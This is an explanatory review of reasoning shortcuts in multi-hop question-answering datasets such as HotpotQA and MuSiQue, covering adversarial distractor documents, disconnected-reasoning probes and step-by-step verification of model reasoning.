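# Reasoning shortcuts in language models and whether decomposed verification can detect them

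## Multi-hop questions, shortcuts and decomposed verification

Researchers use multi-hop questions, which require linking two or more facts, to test whether language models can combine pieces of information rather than look up a single one. The usual test compares only the model's final answer with a reference answer and doesn't check the reasoning. A model can therefore pass without linking the facts, or after getting one of them wrong. Decomposed verification is a family of methods for finding such answers, in which a person or program splits the reasoning into small steps and checks each one separately.

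### A two-hop question and a way around the first hop

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss a question about the Danish goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel. The question is what the IFFHS, an international body for football history and statistics, voted his father to be in 1992. The model receives the question with a set of Wikipedia documents. One document names the father, Peter Schmeichel, and another records that the IFFHS voted him the World's Best Goalkeeper in 1992. Each of these links is a hop, and Peter Schmeichel, who is not named in the question, is the bridge entity that connects the two hops. These two documents are the supporting documents, and the rest are distractors, which are not needed for the answer.

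A model can reach the same answer more easily by looking for a sentence that contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". No distractor mentions an IFFHS vote for anyone else that year, so only one sentence fits, and it contains the answer. The model never has to find out who Kasper Schmeichel's father is. Jiang and Bansal call bypassing this first hop a "reasoning shortcut". More broadly, a reasoning shortcut is any route to the answer that bypasses at least one intended hop.

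Part of the problem comes from how such questions are written. The crowd workers who wrote this one saw the supporting documents but not the distractors, which a retrieval program added afterwards, so nobody could make sure that answering from the full set of documents required both hops. The wording also contributes, because the last part of the Schmeichel question is specific enough to identify one sentence by itself. Jiang and Bansal contrast it with a question about the government position held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer. The phrase "What government position" gives a word-matching model much less information, and a distractor may well mention someone else's government post.

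*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) uses simple probability to describe the incentive to take shortcuts. Suppose a model answers each of a question's *k* hops correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Working through all of them succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*. If the model can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*, that probability does not shrink as the question gets longer. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, the full route succeeds about 66 percent of the time, so a shortcut that works 70 percent of the time succeeds more often. A dataset rewards the intended reasoning only if *r* is below *p*^*k*. Trivedi et al. call the property they want "connected reasoning", meaning that no step can be done correctly without the results of the steps it depends on.

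### Three datasets

The Schmeichel question comes from HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia articles. Most questions have a bridge entity, and others ask for a comparison, such as whether two bands come from the same country. In the "distractor" setting, the model receives two supporting documents and eight distractors, and in the "full wiki" setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

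*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions. The questions were generated with templates from Wikipedia text and Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Each question comes with evidence triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object. For a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, the triples are (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl).

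MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which Trivedi and colleagues composed from existing single-hop questions. They removed a pair of questions if a trained model could answer the second one with the linking name blanked out, or if a model could answer the pair without the documents. One three-hop question is what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling.

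All three datasets come with an intended reasoning path, but that path is not always complete. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to search the supporting documents for an unbroken chain of facts leading to the reference answer. It found none for about 3 percent of the HotpotQA validation questions, 7 percent of those in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14 percent of those in MuSiQue. The model may have overlooked some chains, but a checker may still reject a step in one of these questions because the documents lack a needed fact.

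### Scores for answers and for evidence

The two most common scores in the field are exact match and F1. Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer is the same string as the reference. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "World's Best Goalkeeper", the correct answer "IFFHS World's Best Goalkeeper" scores zero on exact match and 0.86 on F1. The wrong answer "World's Best Player" still gets an F1 of 0.67, because two of its three words match. Kwon and colleagues therefore also use a language model to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

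Neither score covers the reasoning, so HotpotQA also had crowd workers mark the sentences that determine each answer and scored models on finding them. In the distractor setting, the baseline model of Yang and colleagues matched the reference answer on about 45 percent of test questions, but it matched both the answer and the full set of marked sentences on only 12 percent. Human annotators managed both on only 52 percent of a sample, so guesswork by the model doesn't explain the whole gap. Ho and colleagues object that picking out sentences is a yes-or-no classification, which does little to test reasoning. Partly for this reason, they added triples that spell out how one fact leads to the next.

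A common score for automatic checkers is ROC-AUC, the probability that a checker ranks a randomly chosen flawed case above a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### Answering from documents and answering from memory

Language models learn many facts from their training text, so they can answer some multi-hop questions without documents. In a control experiment for *Hi-Q* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received only the questions and reached an exact match of 13.1 percent on MuSiQue, 23.1 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 29.4 percent on HotpotQA. The larger GPT-5 reached 25.0 percent on MuSiQue. When GPT-5 had a search tool and wrote its own follow-up queries, it often filled in bridge entities that the search had never returned. *GRASP* (2026) describes HotpotQA as increasingly viewed as near-solved, partly because current models have memorized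 so many of its answers.

A model can answer a multi-hop question from memory without taking a shortcut, by recalling both facts and combining them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, distinguish this from two kinds of shortcut. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning goes from her birth year, 1984, to the United States. But a model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often in training that it links them directly, or it may produce "United States" because that phrase often follows "the country of". Both shortcuts skip the year, but a test without documents gives the same score whether or not the model used it.

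### Three kinds of right answer

A right answer can have something wrong behind it in three quite different ways.

In the simplest case, the model skipped a hop. It matched "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" to a sentence and copied out "World's Best Goalkeeper". If it explains its answer, it may write only that the IFFHS gave Peter Schmeichel this title in 1992, which is true but omits the link from Kasper Schmeichel to his father.

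A model can also state something false and still reach the right answer. Suppose it reasons that Billy Giles died in Glasgow, that Glasgow is in Scotland, and that Scotland uses the pound sterling. Giles actually died elsewhere in the United Kingdom, but the whole country uses the pound, so the answer is still correct. A spurious correct answer is a correct final answer reached with at least one false or unsupported step, and several groups have measured how often models produce them.

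A model can also write an explanation in which every step is true but reach its answer another way. Suppose it settles on "United States" because it associates the name Scarlett Johansson with that country, and then writes that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning valid if its steps are sound, and faithful if it reflects the information the model actually relied on. The Olympics explanation is valid but not faithful. It also looks complete even though the model skipped a hop, so a single answer can belong to more than one of these cases.

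The Glasgow answer is a lucky error rather than a shortcut. The model in that example took every intended hop, from place of death to part of the country to currency, but got one wrong. A model on a shortcut may get nothing wrong, because it never answers the hop it bypasses. The two also take different tests to detect. A distractor about another IFFHS vote in 1992 would probably mislead the word-matching model, whereas comparing "Glasgow" with the documents reveals the lucky error. The literature does not always distinguish them. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses "shortcut reasoning" for a model that writes invalid steps while guessing the correct answer directly from the question, which combines a bypassed hop with a flawed explanation.

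Even when a question and its documents permit a shortcut, a model may not take it. *AT²PO* (2026) includes a run on the Schmeichel question by a search agent, a language model that can query a copy of Wikipedia. The agent wrote that it first needed to identify the father, searched for "Kasper Schmeichel father", and received a passage naming Peter Schmeichel. It made the first hop, although the question is well known for letting models skip it. To find out whether a model depends on a shortcut, researchers have to change something, as Jiang and Bansal did by adding misleading documents, and see whether the answer changes.

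### What decomposed verification checks

Decomposed verification can start from reasoning that a model has already written, or it can split the question into sub-questions and ask the model each one separately. Much of the work concerns chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The step verifier is the person, language model or other program that judges a single step. Methods define a step differently. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many methods split the text at sentences or blank lines, which gives steps of uneven size. Kwon and colleagues require each step to be a single triple, so that the verifier has one relation between two entities to compare with the documents.

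A verifier may check up to four things. The Billy Giles question can illustrate all of them.

- Whether the step is true. "Billy Giles died in Glasgow" fails.
- Whether the step is grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support it. "Belfast is in Northern Ireland" is true, but it is not grounded if no document mentions it. Conversely, if a tester plants a document that puts Belfast in Scotland, a false step can be perfectly well grounded.
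- Whether the step connects to the one before it. "Billy Giles died in Belfast" followed by "Scotland uses the pound sterling" is a pair of true sentences with nothing to join them.
- Whether the answer follows from the steps. If the reasoning stops at Northern Ireland and the model then answers "pound sterling", the answer is right, but no stated step leads to it.

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) first sort reasoning steps into those that bring in outside facts and those that draw an inference from earlier steps. Annotators check the facts against a source and judge the inferences as if the facts were correct. In one example, a chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, so it fails the factual check, but the conclusion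 follows from the two numbers. Jacovi and colleagues count a chain as correct only if every step is correct.

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. The first three correspond roughly to the checks on grounding, inference and connection. Utility is whether a step helps the model reach the correct answer, which even an unsound step can do. They also warn that many papers call text "faithful" when it agrees with the question and the earlier steps, which is different from reflecting how the model got its answer.

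The four checks do not cover faithfulness in that second sense, because they all compare the written steps with the world, the documents or one another. Nwadike and colleagues propose a separate test, in which the researcher changes a step that ought to matter, such as replacing 1984 with another year in the Olympics explanation, and sees whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same under most such changes, the written steps are weak evidence of how the model reached it.

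## The 2019 experiment by Jiang and Bansal

Jiang and Bansal first counted shortcuts by hand in 50 bridge questions chosen at random from HotpotQA's development set, which researchers keep out of training and use to test models. They found a shortcut like the one in the Schmeichel question in 26 of the 50. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 66 percent. They also looked for distractors that contain all the needed evidence on their own and found none, because a Wikipedia article about one subject rarely goes into detail about another.

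Jiang and Bansal left comparison questions, which make up as much as 21 percent of the development set, unchanged in all tests. To say whether two people are the same age, for example, a model normally needs both birth dates, since few articles compare two people's ages directly.

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a shortcut. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required both hops. Another 35 were answerable in one hop because the distractors were weak, 26 were answerable in one hop because part of the question was redundant, 8 had only one hop to begin with, and 4 had faulty reference answers. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, wrote a program that takes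 the five words on either side of the answer, drops common words such as "the", and flags the question if at least two of the remaining words, and at least 65 percent of them, also occur in the question. It flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions in a subset of HotpotQA, or 21 percent, and only 56 of 5,791 in 2WikiMultiHopQA. The program misses shortcuts that rest on a single word, and it doesn't check whether a distractor contains the same words, so its 21 percent doesn't correct the hand count.

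These counts all describe the questions. To test the models, Jiang and Bansal built documents that would mislead a model only if it skipped the first hop.

### Building the adversarial documents

One question asks which city is home to the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier, an Indian singer and composer, used to work as a software engineer. One supporting document names his employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives the location of its headquarters, Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" by looking for the word "headquarters", without identifying his employer.

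A program called AddDoc closes this shortcut in four steps.

1. It copies the document that contains the answer, here the article on Tata Consultancy Services.
2. It replaces the answer. The program looks up the ten nearest neighbors of "Mumbai" in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together, and picks one that shares no run of more than three letters with the original. Here it picks "Delhi". If no neighbor qualifies, it takes a random answer from another question. In a longer answer it changes a single word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
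3. It replaces the bridge entity. After the second step, the copy places Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi, which would give the question two defensible answers. The program therefore swaps the company's name for a random article title, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting document, the program replaces that too.
4. It balances the titles. A random title would appear nowhere else among the documents, and a model could learn to ignore any document with such a title. The program therefore adds a genuine document with the same title.

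The finished adversarial document describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian information technology company headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra". It fits the last part of the question as well as the real article does. But nothing connects Warrier to this company, so Mumbai is still the only correct answer. Each added document replaces an original distractor, so the total stays at ten.

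The third step works only if the bridge entity is the title of one of the supporting documents. If another name also links the two documents, the copy could still support the false answer. Jiang and Bansal read 50 randomly chosen cases and found no contradiction with the original answer. The true rate of contradictions could still be as high as about 6 percent, but even that is too low to explain the drops in score they later measured.

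### The models

The baseline was close to the state of the art in March 2019. It compares every word of the question with every word of the documents. If *M*(*s*, *j*) is the strength of the match between question word *s* and document word *j*, one of its steps gives each document word the score

*m*(*j*) = max over *s* of *M*(*s*, *j*),

which is its best match with any word in the question. The model then converts these scores into weights that sum to one. A word such as "headquartered" can receive a large weight whether or not the model has identified the employer, so the design is well suited to word matching. Jiang and Bansal call it a single-hop model.

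Their own two-hop model replaces the maximum with a weighted sum,

*m*′(*j*) = Σ over *s* of *c*(*s*) · *M*(*s*, *j*).

A component called the control unit recalculates the weights *c*(*s*) at each hop. Ideally, the words about Warrier's job get most of the weight at the first hop and the words about the headquarters at the second. Training on the final answer alone doesn't teach the model to divide the question this way, so Jiang and Bansal also trained it to point to the bridge entity, Tata Consultancy Services, after the first hop.

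Jiang and Bansal trained a second version of each model to answer the question and mark the supporting sentences. This extra training, which they call supporting-fact supervision, rewards a model for finding the sentence about Warrier's employer even though the answer is elsewhere.

### Scores before and after

The main test inserted four adversarial documents at random positions for each supporting document that contains the answer. For adversarial training, Jiang and Bansal built similar documents from the training questions and added 40 percent of these examples to the regular training set. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, because F1 would give partial credit for "World's Best Defender."

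| Model | Regular training, regular test | Regular training, adversarial test | Adversarial training, regular test | Adversarial training, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Single-hop with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |
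| Two-hop without control unit | 46.12 | 32.46 | 45.20 | 40.32 |
| Two-hop without bridge-entity training | 43.31 | 31.80 | 41.90 | 37.37 |

With regular training, the baseline's score falls by almost 16 points. The drop on bridge questions is larger, because the comparison questions did not change and neither do a model's answers to them. If bridge questions make up about 80 percent of the set, the baseline falls by nearly 20 points on them.

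Supporting-fact supervision barely changes the baseline's regular score but adds more than 7 points to its adversarial score. A model that has learned to find the sentence about the first hop seems less likely to pick the wrong company. But the same supervision lowers the two-hop model's adversarial score from 34.71 to 32.30. Jiang and Bansal suggest that, without this extra task, the two-hop model scores higher because it overfits to predicting answers.

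Jiang and Bansal describe the two-hop model as more robust than the baseline, and its adversarial score is 8 points higher. But it also scores 5 points higher without the adversarial documents, and it loses 13 points when they are added. The single-hop model with supporting facts loses 9, and its adversarial score is less than a point below the two-hop model's. On these numbers, a two-hop design did no more to protect a model from the adversarial documents than training a single-hop model to mark its evidence.

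Adversarial training helped every model, and the two versions with supporting-fact supervision then scored within half a point of their results on regular documents. Moving the adversarial documents to the front made no real difference. Doubling their number to eight per answer document lowered the adversarially trained baseline's score by another 3.5 points and its supporting-fact version's by 1.2.

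The last two rows of the table are ablations, which remove one part of a model to see what it contributes. Without bridge-entity training, the two-hop model loses about 4 points on the regular test and 3 on the adversarial one. Even after adversarial training, the two-hop model without bridge-entity training does no better than the single-hop baseline, so the second hop is of little use unless the model has been taught what to look for in the first. Removing the control unit matters less, and lowers the score by only 0.4 points after adversarial training. Jiang and Bansal conclude that intermediate supervision is important for learning compositional reasoning. Bridge-entity training clearly improves accuracy, but the drop from the regular to the adversarial test is slightly larger with it (13.0 points) than without it (11.5), so the ablation doesn't show that it reduced reliance on shortcuts.

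In a later paper, *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) built a model from separate modules, including one that finds an entity and one that uses it to move to the next document. With regular training, the model scored 50.13 on the regular test and 44.70 on the adversarial one, a much smaller drop than any in the table. Some of this advantage may come from the training procedure, which used development questions to tune the component that arranges the modules. The adversarial test also uses development questions.

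The other result concerns BERT, a language model that Google trained on large amounts of text before anyone adapted it to particular tasks. In slides for a workshop talk, *Interpretability and Robustness for Multi-Hop QA*, Bansal (2019) reports how often BERT picked exactly the two supporting documents. Its score fell from 89.44 to 44.67 percent when the adversarial documents were present, and adversarial training brought it back up to 80.14 percent. The weakness was therefore not limited to small models without such pretraining, although this test measured the choice of documents rather than the answers.

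### Why the drop points to shortcuts

The argument depends on the adversarial documents leaving the question, both supporting documents and the correct answer, Mumbai, unchanged. A model that first identifies Tata Consultancy Services does not need a document about Valencia Street Circuit Limited, but one that only looks for a headquarters now has several candidates and no way to choose between them.

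The location of the errors also supports this explanation. Jiang and Bansal examined the questions that the baseline answered correctly with the regular documents but incorrectly with the adversarial ones. In 96.3 percent of these failures, the predicted answer overlapped at least one adversarial document. Four of the ten documents were adversarial, so a wrong answer from a randomly chosen document would come from one of them about 40 percent of the time. After adversarial training the baseline failed less often, but the predicted answer still overlapped an adversarial document in 95.4 percent of the remaining failures.

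Overlap is a loose criterion, though. The models predict the first and last words of an answer separately, and some predicted answers began in one document and ended several documents later. A span that long will often include text from an adversarial document without singling out its false answer. In those cases the adversarial text disrupted the model but may not have exposed a shortcut.

Other causes could account for part of the drop. An adversarial document is nearly a copy of the real one, so a model might find the right company but fail to identify which of five similar passages describes it. The test also replaces at least half of the original distractors with text unlike anything in the regular training data, such as an account of a street circuit that sells consulting services. The experiment has no control that adds equally odd near-copies without a rival answer, for instance by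 removing the sentence about the headquarters. If scores had barely changed with such a control, the rival answer would have been the likely cause of the drop.

Even a simple test can leave both explanations open. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) gave the language model LLaMA2-7B short chains of facts about invented names, such as a species that belongs to a genus and a genus that belongs to a family. Adding one unrelated chain halved the probability of the correct answer. The model may have linked the facts until the extra chain interfered, or it may have named the only family in the text and then had to guess when there were two.

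The drop therefore isn't an exact count of shortcut answers. It may be too large because distraction can also cause errors, or too small because a word-matching model with five candidates will sometimes pick the right one by luck. The result is good evidence that the baseline relied on shortcuts for a substantial number of questions, but it doesn't show which ones.

The recovery after adversarial training is harder to interpret. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a rule for such cases. If a model does well on a difficult test set after a little training on similar examples, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails, the model itself has a weakness. The models with supporting-fact supervision recovered almost completely, so by this rule their original failures came mostly from HotpotQA, where word matching rarely gave wrong answers on the training questions.

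But recovery doesn't prove that a model has learned to take both hops. Min and colleagues tested a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine two of them. When they replaced the distractors with real Wikipedia paragraphs chosen to mislead it, its F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. Retraining on such distractors raised its F1 to 60.10, although it still couldn't combine paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal's models might likewise have learned to recognize the planted documents. The title-balancing step guards against one such cue, and models trained without that step did equally well on title-balanced tests, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on titles. This check doesn't rule out subtler cues, such as a company with the name of a racetrack, though Jiang and Bansal treat the improvement as a sign of real multi-hop reasoning in their published abstract.

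### Questions that new documents cannot repair

The shortcut still works on some questions after the adversarial documents are added, because one document answers them completely. Jiang and Bansal give the example of a question about who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. One sentence in the article on *The Babadook* includes both the producer and the fact that the film was Kent's directorial debut, so a model can find the answer without identifying the film first.

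No adversarial document can change this. If it gives a different producer for Kent's debut, it contradicts the correct answer. If it describes someone else's debut, it no longer matches the question, and a model can reject it by comparing names. In the Warrier question, by contrast, the article with the answer never mentions Warrier, so the program can change the company without changing the clue that identifies it.

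Such questions may be common. In Min and colleagues' sample, the 26 questions with redundant parts and the 8 single-hop questions would stay answerable in one hop regardless of the distractors. These 34 make up about a third of the bridge questions. A correct answer on the adversarial test is therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning unless someone has checked that the question requires two hops.

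Jiang and Bansal advise writers of multi-hop questions not to make the last part too specific, and recommend wording like that of the Corliss Archer question. Min and colleagues use the same question as an example of weak distractors, because only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position. A model can find her by looking for the right type of person. When Min and colleagues cut questions down to five words, starting from the question word, their single-paragraph model still reached an F1 of 52.13, compared with 67.08 on the full questions. Vaguer wording makes word matching harder, but it doesn't help much if the documents contain only one plausible candidate.

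### What the experiment did not test

Jiang and Bansal changed the documents, trained some models on intermediate facts, and scored the final answers. They did not test decomposed verification, because no person or program checked the individual steps behind an answer. The two-hop model learns to point to a bridge entity, and a verifier could have compared its choice with "Tata Consultancy Services", but the paper reports no score for this step. The results therefore can't show how many correct answers came with the wrong bridge entity, or how many of those a step-by-step check would have caught. The models also wrote no explanations, so of the three ways to be right for the wrong reason, the experiment addresses only the skipped hop.

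The experiment's question-answering models were small networks that learned the task from HotpotQA, including whatever shortcuts its training questions allowed. Large language models can answer such questions without that training, and they may go wrong in other ways. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, object that the 2019 documents are too isolated to test large language models properly. The document about Valencia Street Circuit Limited offers a false second hop, but no other document supplies a false first hop that leads to it. A model could dismiss the document as unconnected without working out where Warrier was employed. They also point out that such a test is informative only when scores drop, since a steady score may just mean that the distractors were too easy. Later work, including *CRiT-QA* by Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026),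 adds whole chains of false facts rather than isolated documents.

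## Later tests that withhold or change the evidence

Jiang and Bansal left both supporting documents in place and added misleading ones. A more direct test removes evidence needed for the intended reasoning. If the model still gives the right answer, it can reach that answer without finding every required fact in the documents.

### Models that read one passage at a time

The earliest tests of this kind restricted the model and left the documents unchanged. Min and colleagues used their single-paragraph version of BERT, which gave an answer and a "no answer" score for each paragraph. A program then kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. The model's F1 of 67 on HotpotQA was within three points of the best system in their comparison, although most of the other scores came from a different set of questions.

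One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The model is meant to use the reserve to identify the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the model can look for an animal's former name and ignore the reserve.

People can also often answer bridge questions without the paragraph for the first hop. Min and colleagues gave 200 of these questions to graduate students in language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs reached an F1 of 87, and a different group, who did not see the first-hop paragraph, reached 82. Some students in the second group may have already known the missing fact, but for most questions its absence made little difference.

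Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others and then picked one. In HotpotQA, the chosen sentence contained the answer 57.2 percent of the time, versus 5.4 percent for a random choice. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A sentence about the Oberoi Group, "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", repeats so much of the question that a model can pick it without connecting the family to the company. The test is somewhat lenient, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model doesn't have to choose among them.

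Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one that also read the documents. The wrong options were random names from the documents, so many were probably of the wrong type, such as a person when the answer was a city.

None of these experiments shows how often a model that is able to combine passages takes a shortcut instead.

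### The disconnected-reasoning probe

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian et al., 2020) introduces a test that works on any model. "DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning, in which a model never uses one supporting fact to select or interpret another. The paper's example question is, in effect, which country became independent when the Cold War began. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. A model should use the year in the first fact to find the second. But if India is the only country in the documents with a date for its independence, the model can find the answer without the year.

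The tester runs the model *M* twice on the question *Q*, each time removing one supporting fact from the full set of facts *C*:

*M*(*Q*, *C* without *f*₁) gives answer *a*₁ with confidence *s*₁

*M*(*Q*, *C* without *f*₂) gives answer *a*₂ with confidence *s*₂

The tester then keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is correct, the model meets the DiRe condition on that question. Neither run contains both facts, so the model cannot have connected them from the text. In the example, the first run lacks the date of the Cold War but still includes the sentence about India. A model that looks for any independence with a date will therefore answer "India" with confidence.

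If a question has *n* supporting facts, the tester divides them into two groups in every possible way and removes one group at a time. There are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 such divisions, so three facts give three divisions and four facts give seven. Success on any one division meets the condition.

To score a whole dataset, Trivedi and colleagues take the smaller of two F1 values for each question, one with the full documents and one from the probe, and average these across questions. They attribute the rest of the model's F1 to combining facts. XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. A much simpler network gained about as many points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from questions that XLNet could answer without seeing both facts together.

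As a check, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its scores on the full documents and on the probe were nearly identical, as expected for a model that never combines paragraphs. The 17.5 is still an estimate, because a model that already knows when the Cold War began can connect 1947 to India with *f*₁ missing, and the probe will classify this sound reasoning as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which grows as models learn more facts in training.

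They also proposed a harder version of the task. Each question appears with three sets of documents, one complete and two missing a supporting fact, and the model gets credit only if it correctly judges whether each set is sufficient. This lowered the F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. On a stricter measure that also scores the choice of supporting sentences, XLNet could reach 36 this way with the harder task and 47 with Jiang and Bansal's adversarial documents. Combining the two lowered the score only to 33.

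### Building MuSiQue to resist shortcuts

Trivedi and the same three colleagues then tried to prevent shortcuts while building a dataset, MuSiQue. They tested the link between two hops before anyone wrote the full question.

The researchers started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two if the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second. For example, the answer to "At what location did Billy Giles die?" is Belfast, which appears in "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?" They then tested both questions in each pair. The second had to be hard for trained models to answer with the linking name, here "Belfast", blanked out. The models were given the supporting paragraph and nine distractors, and only 26.5 percent of the second questions passed. The first question had to be hard to answer without its paragraph, and 74.5 percent passed. The researchers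 joined the surviving pairs into chains of up to four hops, and crowd workers rewrote each chain as one question.

Two other precautions limit what a model can learn from the dataset itself. The training questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions. The distractors are supporting paragraphs from other questions in the pool, so a model cannot recognize the useful paragraphs by their style.

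Trivedi and colleagues measured the effect of each step by leaving it out and testing a model that answers from a single paragraph. This model has an F1 of 32.0 on the finished dataset, 41.7 with distractors from the whole of Wikipedia, 59.2 without the filter for disconnected pairs, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split into training and test questions. Keeping the training and test sets apart therefore had the largest effect.

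The one-paragraph model scores 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a similar earlier check, Ho and colleagues found an F1 of 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8.7 points below HotpotQA. They concluded that many of their questions require multi-hop reasoning, but a model that cannot do it still earned more than half the available points.

MuSiQue also has the lowest score for disconnected reasoning, at 37.8, compared with 63.4 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 68.8 for HotpotQA. But it is harder for every model. When given all the documents, the same type of model scores 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, so the disconnected score is about 80 percent of the full score on both. These figures therefore don't show that a correct answer on MuSiQue is more likely to come from connected reasoning than one on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

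### False paths for large language models

The 2019 adversarial documents did not affect large language models as they had earlier models. When Bhuiya and colleagues added them to 2,000 questions, the F1 of Meta's Llama-2-13B rose from 50.3 to 51.7, and that of Mistral's Mixtral stayed at 58.0. Evidently, these models did not find most of their answers by matching words with the question. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built distractors that form a complete but false path.

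One question asks how many people the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games can seat. The supporting documents name the arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and give its seating as 3,677. The false path takes three steps to build:

1. Split the question into its two sub-questions, one about the arena and one about its capacity.
2. Change a detail in the first sub-question. Here a program replaces "home games" with "playoff games".
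3. Have GPT-4 invent answers to the altered sub-questions and write a paragraph for each. One paragraph says that the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other says that this arena holds 4,500 people.

The new paragraphs replace ordinary distractors, so the total stays at ten paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores for the same questions with and without the new paragraphs.

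| Model | Original documents | With false paths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

GPT-3.5 had the largest relative loss, 45 percent, when four false paragraphs cut its score from 78.5 to 43.1. GPT-4's score fell less in the same condition, from 91.1 to 77.0, though it was tested on a smaller sample.

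Bhuiya and colleagues also varied the false paragraphs to see what lowered scores. When all the false paragraphs imitated only the second hop, much as the 2019 documents did, GPT-3.5 lost 16 points instead of 24, and the other large language models also lost less. Longformer, a smaller model trained on HotpotQA, lost more, which fits the idea that such training teaches word matching. It is less clear whether the two false paragraphs need to be connected to each other. Llama-2-13B lost 15 points when they were connected and 7 when they weren't, but GPT-3.5 lost slightly more when they weren't.

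A model that answers "4,500" may have made both hops, from the team to an arena and from the arena to its capacity, but overlooked the word "home". The drop is better evidence that models miss details than that they take the shortcut Jiang and Bansal described. Some of the questions may also be hard for people. Five participants who saw only the relevant sentences answered 71 percent of 49 questions correctly on average, and the study had no comparison group without the false paragraphs.

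Withholding evidence gave a result closer to the earlier results. Without the first-hop paragraph, Llama-2-13B still had an F1 of 44.2 on the DiRe test questions, compared with 68.7 on a similar set with complete documents. The model had no training specific to HotpotQA, so it either used shortcuts it hadn't learned from that dataset or supplied the missing facts from memory.

### Shortcuts in answers from memory

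When a model answers without documents, there is no passage to remove, so Yang and colleagues looked for questions whose shortcut was probably absent from the training text. Their main concern was a learned association between the first entity in the question and the answer, such as "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States".

Most companies do not release their training text, so Yang and colleagues used about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. They dropped a question if any name for the first entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer, or if a different well-known fact connected the two. Their own Olympics example fails the second test because Johansson was born in the United States, which is also the answer.

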